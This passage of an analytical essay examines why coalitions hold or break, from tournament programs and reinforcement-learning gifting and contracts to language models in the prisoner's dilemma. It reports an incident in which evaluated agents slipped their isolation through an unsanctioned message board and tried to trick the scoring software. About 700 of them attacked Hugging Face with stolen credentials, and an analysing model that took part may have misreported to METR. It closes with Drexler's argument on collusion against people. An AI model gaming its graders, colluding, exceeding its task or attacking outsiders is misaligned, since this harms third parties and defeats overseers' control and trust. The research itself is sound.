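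Leaving after a good result is harder to prevent than refusing a single payment, because sharing looks attractive to everyone until they know who has won. Suppose that each of two authors has a 20 per cent chance of winning a prize of 600 alone. If they work together, there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them wins, and they agree to split the prize. Each then expects 180 per tournament instead of 120. But whoever wins can keep 300 more by leaving at once. If another tournament follows with probability p each time, the winner has a reason to stay only if

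60p/(1 − p) ≥ 300,

or p ≥ 5/6. Within a match, cooperation needs a probability of only 1/2. The winner of a tournament is a poor partner to rely on because the temptation is five times the yearly benefit, if the tournament is annual.

*The sustainability of contribution norms with income dynamics* (2025) analyses a similar problem, in which people with changing incomes repeatedly make voluntary transfers to one another. A government can set a proportional income tax before they start. If collecting and redistributing the tax wasted nothing, the best policy would equalise all incomes and make voluntary transfers irrelevant. Similarly, an organiser who paid each author's share directly would make trust unnecessary. If public redistribution is less efficient than private giving, the government has to weigh the lost efficiency against the risk that people stop giving.

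### Taxes in simulated coalitions

Most experiments on payoff sharing use agents that adapt their behaviour, unlike the fixed programs in tournaments. In 2009, Juan Burguillo-Rial simulated coalitions in the spatial prisoner's dilemma, where agents on a grid play their neighbours. He adapted an earlier model of Axelrod's in which coalitions form and dissolve and members pay taxes. In models of this type, a leader receives the taxes and determines how the whole coalition behaves, and agents join if membership benefits them. Burguillo-Rial found that such coalitions helped the agents cooperate.

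The highest tax a member will accept depends on what it would earn outside the coalition. An agent that would otherwise be stuck in mutual defection goes from 1 point a turn to 3 by joining a cooperative coalition, so it should be willing to give up to two thirds of its 3 points. If outsiders cooperate anyway, any tax gives members a reason to leave.

*How Coalitions Enhance Cooperation in the IPD over Complex Networks* (Peleteiro, Burguillo and Bazzan, 2012) combined coalition formation with learning and replaced the grid with irregular networks. *Emerging Cooperation on Complex Networks* (Salazar, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues) let coalitions emerge in large populations without central control. Weerakoon returned to the spatial game in *Coalition Formation for Simulating and Analyzing Iterative Prisoner's Dilemma* and looked for ways to use coalitions against the overuse of shared resources.

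This work is mainly about whether agents join a coalition and stay in it. When a leader dictates every member's moves, a member can't stay in the coalition and quietly break its rules, as David and Multicore did. The leader who collects the tax has a kind of control that no leader of a tournament coalition had over programs by other authors.

### Gifts and contracts among learning agents

Another line of research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten such agents to collect apples in a game called Harvest. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all in an area that the agents have stripped. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a second beam, which divides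 a gift of 1 point among all agents in range, and compared three rules:

- The giver pays for the gift out of its own reward.
- Each agent has a fixed budget of 40 points per episode that it can only give away.
- Each agent earns 1 point of such a budget for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents stripped the area and earned very little from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. Both budget rules led to the same collapse. Only the agents whose gifts were deducted from their own reward avoided it, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

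Under all three rules, the agents eventually stopped giving, because each did better by accepting gifts and making none. Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit of gifting to a side effect. Early in training, the agents often acted at random, and an agent that made a random gift lost a point if anybody was in range. Agents therefore learned to remove their neighbours to avoid this loss, and this skill later helped them keep the number of harvesters down.

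Lupu and Precup also found some evidence of a direct effect. When they switched off both beams to test the agents, those trained with costly gifts harvested more sustainably for a while, but eventually became greedy too. The agents looked identical to each other, so they could not recognise and exclude one that took gifts without returning them. Lupu and Precup name that ability as a condition for lasting generosity.

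Gifts can help more when cooperating is risky but no agent gains by defecting against a cooperator. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studied Stag Hunt, in which hunting the stag together brings the most food but an agent that hunts the stag alone suffers a large loss. A gift reduces the partner's risk, which encourages it to join the hunt. In repeated games, gifts can also create new equilibria in which an agent cooperates only if it receives a gift.

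Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, replaced voluntary gifts with binding contracts. One agent proposes a rule for moving rewards between agents, which takes effect only if all of them accept it. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always gains an agent 1 point, they make a defector pay a cooperator a fine of 1.5 points. Cooperation then becomes the best choice whatever the other agent does. At the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fine of slightly more than 2 points would be enough. The advantage of a fine over passing on 40 per cent is that no points change hands while everyone cooperates. But a fine requires somebody to observe each defection, whereas a fixed share requires only the final scores.

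They trained groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents in five games, with five independent runs each. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the highest possible total with contracts, while agents trained separately or with gifts fell well below it. In more complicated games, the agents had trouble learning which contracts to propose, but training them first on randomly chosen contracts mostly solved this. The total was then at least as high as when a single controller directed all the agents, except in a simple investment game and in Harvest with two agents, who hardly got in each other's way and did best without any arrangement.

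In one of the five games, several cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1, so the ambulance can easily pay the cars to hold back. Agents with contracts did much better in this game than those trained separately. A leader in the prisoner's dilemma has no such surplus to pay from if the member would otherwise have cooperated with it.

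Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that such contracts lead to the highest total in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts. However, the proposer takes the entire gain, which is awkward for coalitions. If two members would otherwise defect and get 1 point each, a contract raises their total to 6, but the proposer can keep 5 and leave the other member with 1, the same as without the contract. The guarantee of the highest total no longer holds if several agents can make proposals. The contracts also change the rewards directly, so agents cannot break them, and the experiments could not test refusal to pay.

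Whether a contract produces cooperation also depends on who has to agree to it. *CoopEval* (2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 proof that unilateral promises of payment do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if only one member binds itself to pay a fine for defecting, its partner can count on its cooperation and collect 5 points by defecting, so neither wants to be the only one bound. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) adds that players may use payments to steer their opponents' behaviour to their own advantage. Later designs address these problems by letting payments grow in small steps or by requiring everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect.

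In the scheme of Willis and colleagues, players agree once, before the game, on the shares they will pass on, so they don't have to bargain over individual moves. Willis and colleagues calculated the smallest sufficient shares but did not train agents to use them. For games without a regular structure, the calculation took 0.02 seconds with 8 players and 86 seconds with 17, about three times as long for each additional player. At that rate, it would take around two hours for a coalition of 21. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies their measure to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face next.

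### Language models that write their own contracts

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly given these problems to language models, which can negotiate in ordinary language. In *CoopEval*, each agent designs a contract for a social dilemma, and the agents then choose one by approval voting, in which each agent may vote for as many contracts as it likes. This means no single proposer can dictate the terms.

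*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a bargaining test in which self-interested agents write contracts ranging from formal rules to plain language. Models of various sizes performed poorly when the agents' positions were unequal. Led coalitions are unequal by design, so their members would face the kind of negotiation these models handled badly.

A payment can also help show why an agent doesn't cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines tasks in which agents need information from one another but neither gain nor lose by sharing it. Explicit instructions to share helped, yet most models still fell short of perfect play. When the researchers paid agents for sharing, some models improved markedly, which indicates that they had already been able to cooperate but had lacked a reason to. Agents could have exploited the payment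 by sending the same information repeatedly, so the researchers cancelled duplicate transfers.

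## Coalitions of AI agents

A tournament program follows fixed rules, so only its author can decide to betray a coalition. An AI agent, here a language model that works on a task over many steps, makes decisions as it works, so it might break or keep an agreement against its owner's wishes. The table shows how five conditions would affect internal defection if the earlier results carry over to AI agents.

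| Condition | Internal defection becomes | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same owner | Less likely | The agents don't pursue the owner's goals |
| All agents are copies of one model | Less likely | Each copy cares only about its own score |
| Agents remember and report each other's conduct | Less likely | Reports are false, or nobody acts on them |
| Agents can inspect each other | Less likely | What they can read doesn't determine what the other agent does |
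| Agents share one reward | Less likely | Loyalty lowers the group's total |

### Owners, copies and rewards

The Southampton programs had no reason to betray each other, because one team owned them all. A hundred agents that a company owns and puts to work on one project are in a similar position. Agents that represent different customers are more like the programs of 2001 and 2020, whose authors each wanted to win. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that an agent negotiating a contract shouldn't "split the difference" if it can get its client a better deal. For the same reason, an agent that serves its client well would leave a coalition once the client stood to gain from it.

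Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which might remove the temptation to defect even in a single turn. Suppose an agent expects a copy of itself to make the same move with probability s. Cooperating earns it 3s points on average, and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is at least as good if s ≥ 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This calculation treats the agent's move as evidence of the copy's. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, because the agent's move has no influence on the copy's. An agent that considers only the effects of its move would still defect.

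Copies can also have conflicting goals. If they all have the same goal, such as finishing a piece of software, it doesn't matter to them which one contributes most. But if each aims for the highest score for itself, they are competing, like twenty authors who have entered the same program in a tournament and all hope to come first.

Agents that exchange messages could keep a shared record of each other's conduct, which tournament programs lacked. The record would deter a mimic only if members trusted the reports in it and acted on them, and an agent might gain by reporting falsely. Oesterheld's article for the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a similar problem in academic peer review, where reviewers have a reason to mark down papers that compete with their own. Organisers can avoid this by assigning reviewers only papers that don't compete with theirs.

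Whether agents have such a reason depends partly on their training, which can reward an agent for its own result, the group's result or its rank. A joint reward removes the gain from exploiting a fellow member, as a common pool does, but gives nobody a reason to fight outsiders at a loss. Rewards by rank can make betrayal attractive even if it usually fails. Oesterheld compares a safe 90 points, enough for a place between 10th and 20th, with a gamble that has a one-in-ten chance of bringing 100 points and first place, and otherwise brings nothing. The gamble averages only 10 points but is the better choice if only the top places bring a reward. A member that could win only by posing as the leader might face a similar choice.

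### Language models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Several recent experiments show how language models treat one opponent at a time. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven population tournaments. Six of the tournaments ran for five generations and had 24 players: two copies each of two models and ten programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. On every turn, a model received the payoffs, the probability that the match would end and the moves so far, and gave its reasons before choosing. The models made almost 32,000 decisions in all.

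The tournaments differed mainly in how likely each turn was to be the last. The table shows how often the newer Google model and the newer OpenAI model cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after a turn | Chance of another turn | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

At these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another turn is at least one half. The chance is lower in the last row's conditions, and only Gemini adjusted to them. It grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third generation. GPT-4o mini cooperated with opponents that nearly always defected, and so helped Gemini as an ordinary member helps a leader, although nobody had arranged it.

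Each tournament ran only once, so chance may have affected which players survived. The cooperation rates are more reliable because they are based on many decisions, but they describe small models that are old by 2026 standards.

In the seventh tournament, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played each other and two simple programs, and all three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of turns. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that even Gemini, usually the least cooperative, recognised that its opponents could reciprocate. That may be true, but the cooperation rate alone doesn't show it, because tit-for-tat, which only copies its opponent's last move, would also have cooperated more against such cooperative opponents.

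In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models to write whole strategies instead of choosing individual moves, which is closer to a traditional tournament. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompt styles. The researchers had these converted into programs, which played matches of 1,000 turns. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's programs earned the following averages per turn.

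| Opponent | Aggressive programs earn | Cooperative programs earn | Neutral programs earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

The researchers then ran a Moran process, in which higher scorers are more likely to be copied, 100 times for each set-up of 12 players. When each run started with four players of each kind, aggressive players took over in 14 per cent of runs with GPT-4o and 4 per cent with Claude, compared with the 33 per cent expected if scores made no difference. When each run started with eight aggressive players, they took over in 66 per cent of runs with GPT-4o's strategies, almost the 67 per cent expected by chance.

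The scores in the table explain this result. With eight aggressive programs and two of each of the other kinds, all three kinds average about 1.94 points a turn. Like an equal fighting coalition, the aggressive programs do relatively better as their numbers grow, even though they don't recognise one another.

When noise altered one move in ten, aggressive strategies usually took over more often. When the prompt asked Claude to criticise and revise its strategy, they took over in 37 per cent of runs from a balanced start, up from 16 per cent without noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides restrained aggression, because an opponent can't be sure that a defection was deliberate. A coalition member could also use noise to hide deliberate defections.

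Neither experiment tested a coalition. The players could not make agreements before a match and could judge an opponent only by its moves. The results show how readily a model or its strategies exploit a partner, but not whether an agent would betray a group it has joined.

### Reading an opponent's program

Agents that act through programs can let others read in advance what they will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well 12 language models understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten turns with an opponent that always cooperates. A fighting coalition would ask much the same question about a supposed member, because a mimic, unlike a loyal member, cooperates with peaceful outsiders.

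The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88 per cent of the programs correctly after the researchers removed the comments and strategy names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Some of the other models did worse than a coin toss when they had to answer immediately. They did much better when they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that involved chance were harder to judge.

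An accuracy of 88 per cent would be too low for a large coalition. If the errors were independent, a member would judge all 19 fellow members correctly only 9 per cent of the time. A mimic would probably be harder to judge than the programs in the test, whose authors had no reason to mislead a reader. Running the other program is a better check when an agent can do so, and the researchers determined the correct answers this way. Reading the code is mainly useful when there are too many possible opponents to try.

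In a further experiment, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote ten programs, and each program played a ten-turn match. Before writing the next program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs could read each other's current code. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to deceive whenever it helped, including by writing misleading code.

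The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much more than their opponents. The cooperative agents focused on countermeasures and were the most likely to imitate the opponent's program directly. The results were similar in a game where two players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other takes one of theirs. The experiments used a single model and ten runs for each pairing, so they are modest evidence that visible code can protect two agents from each other. They do not test mimics, because a pair has no outsiders.

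*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with being the first to use language models as approximate interpreters for program equilibrium, in which programs respond to each other's code. The approach works only for agents that commit to a program. If a model instead decides each move during play, its choices depend on a neural network that other agents can't read the way they can read code.

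### A coalition that nobody planned

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large group that agents formed during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board that one agent had set up. About 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

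Nobody had arranged the group beforehand, so it was not a coalition in the sense used for tournament programs. Its members also had much less reason to betray each other, because one agent could cheat its way to a pass without preventing another from doing the same, whereas a tournament has only one first place. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scoring software, which would have helped them all.

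METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when it gained the most participants. Agents could have more than one motive. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring software and only 21 as wanting to help other agents or the group, though METR did not check the classification in detail. Most of the cooperation may therefore not have required loyalty.

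Some agents did make sacrifices. The group ran experiments that were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent carried them out. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and argued that an agent whose task was already lost had nothing to lose by volunteering. Such agents gave up little by staying loyal, much like an author who cares only about first place and can't win it. But at least one agent agreed to take part while it still had a very large budget.

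Others hesitated. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to postpone it by two hours, and apparently gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment also prepared to run it, but called it off minutes before the end because the risk to its own task seemed too great. Of these events, this is the closest parallel to a member that quietly stops fighting, although the agent had only volunteered and broke no rule.

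The group also had coordinators. The most prominent early one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. This coordinator organised research whose results were available to everyone on the board, whereas a tournament leader gains points at its helpers' expense.

Agents worried about impostors because they had no reliable way to tell who had written a message. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it, so unlike a recognition code, it would prevent an ordinary member from posing as the leader. Signatures worked only if agents used them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

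### The agents that did not join

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 took part in the attack. Most of the other 500 probably did not refuse to join but were not using the board at the time, since METR found that the 700 made up the vast majority of the agents active there during the attack. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them soon joined, so at most about 50 did not.

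METR describes one agent that refused entirely because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to shut down or delete any of the company's servers but went on using stolen credentials. Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely changed what they did.

The agent's refusal to join the attack protected nobody, because the others could carry on without it. METR does not mention the agent trying to warn anyone or obstruct the attack. METR noticed no free-riding, meaning agents that used the group's work while doing only what served their own task, although a small fraction did keep to their own tasks. Agents also came into conflict. For example, an agent changed shared files that another had asked everyone to leave alone, and the affected agent could not tell whether this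 was carelessness or sabotage.

A few agents secretly working against the group could have escaped notice. For some questions, METR examined random samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. If one agent in a hundred had worked against the group, a sample of 30 would have missed all of them 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did much of the analysis, had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account.

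About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 agents whose transcripts showed contact with the board. If these rough figures are comparable, about 29 per cent of the Sol agents joined the attack, compared with 62 per cent of the research model's copies. The research model's copies may have been more willing to work together, but the two models may also have been active at different times.

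The cooperation may have other explanations. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which METR did not investigate further. The group's members also never had to compete with each other. A large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The events show that copies with a common goal can cooperate on a large scale for several days, but not that they would do so if they could gain by betraying each other.

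### Whether collusion among AI systems would break down

Whether fragile coalitions of agents are good or bad for people depends on whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. Agents with the same goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may collude when people don't want them to cooperate. Making agreements between agents easier to keep can reduce conflict, but it can also help agents collude against people.

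K. Eric Drexler has argued that people can prevent such collusion without limiting how intelligent the systems are. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a range of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. He considers collusion fragile under conditions that developers could easily create. In the terms used for tournaments, the argument has five steps:

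1. Developers can give a problem to several AI systems instead of relying on one.
2. They can choose systems that differ in training, knowledge and task, so that these don't automatically share a goal or make the same choice.
3. A plan to deceive people works only if every system that could expose it keeps quiet.
4. Developers can reward a system for exposing the plan and prevent the others from retaliating.
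5. Each system then gains by exposing the plan, whatever the others do, so the plan is likely to fail.

The fourth step deliberately creates the situation that made tournament coalitions vulnerable, in which a member gains by breaking the rules and the others can't punish it. The more systems a plan depends on, the less likely it is to stay secret. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the probability that it stays secret is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

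However, copies of one model may not decide independently. The next table shows the same calculation for 20 agents, assuming that copies always make the same choice and different models choose independently.

| Different models among the 20 agents | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

If all the agents are copies of a single model, adding more provides no protection. The copies may also be unwilling to expose each other. If they all want the plan to succeed more than any reward for themselves, a member has nothing to gain by betraying the rest, as with the Southampton programs. A large group of copies could then behave almost like a single agent.

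Both assumptions behind the table are extreme. Models from different companies may make correlated choices because they are trained on similar data. Copies of one model don't always agree, because they have different tasks and information. The agent that refused to join the attack in July 2026 shows that a few copies can act differently from the majority.

That attack is a poor test of Drexler's argument because two of the argument's conditions weren't met. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and nothing in METR's account suggests that an agent could expect a reward for exposing the others. The attack does show why the third step matters, because an agent that merely declines to take part stops a plan only if the plan can't work without it.

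Another objection is that highly capable systems could find ways to coordinate that their developers had not foreseen. They would have a reason to look for such ways if they would all be better off colluding than exposing each other. There are certainly possible groups of advanced systems whose members would betray each other, but knowing this isn't enough for developers to put such a group together. The risk seems greatest with only two systems that can communicate freely, and some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups reject it in that case.

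The tournaments only partly support the fifth step. Most members of the 2020 coalition kept their promise, but two of them did so only because they had found no way to cheat. A reward for exposing a plan would lead AI systems to expose it only if they valued the reward more than the plan's success and believed that the others could not retaliate.

Developers who make collusion harder in this way may also lose cooperation they want. Agents that buy and sell for different clients can keep their agreements more easily if they remember who broke earlier ones, but colluding agents could use the same memory to punish an informer. A shared reward helps a team finish its work but also removes a member's reason to report the team's misconduct. Rewarding every accusation gives agents a reason to accuse innocent partners, and agents that expect this may avoid working together.
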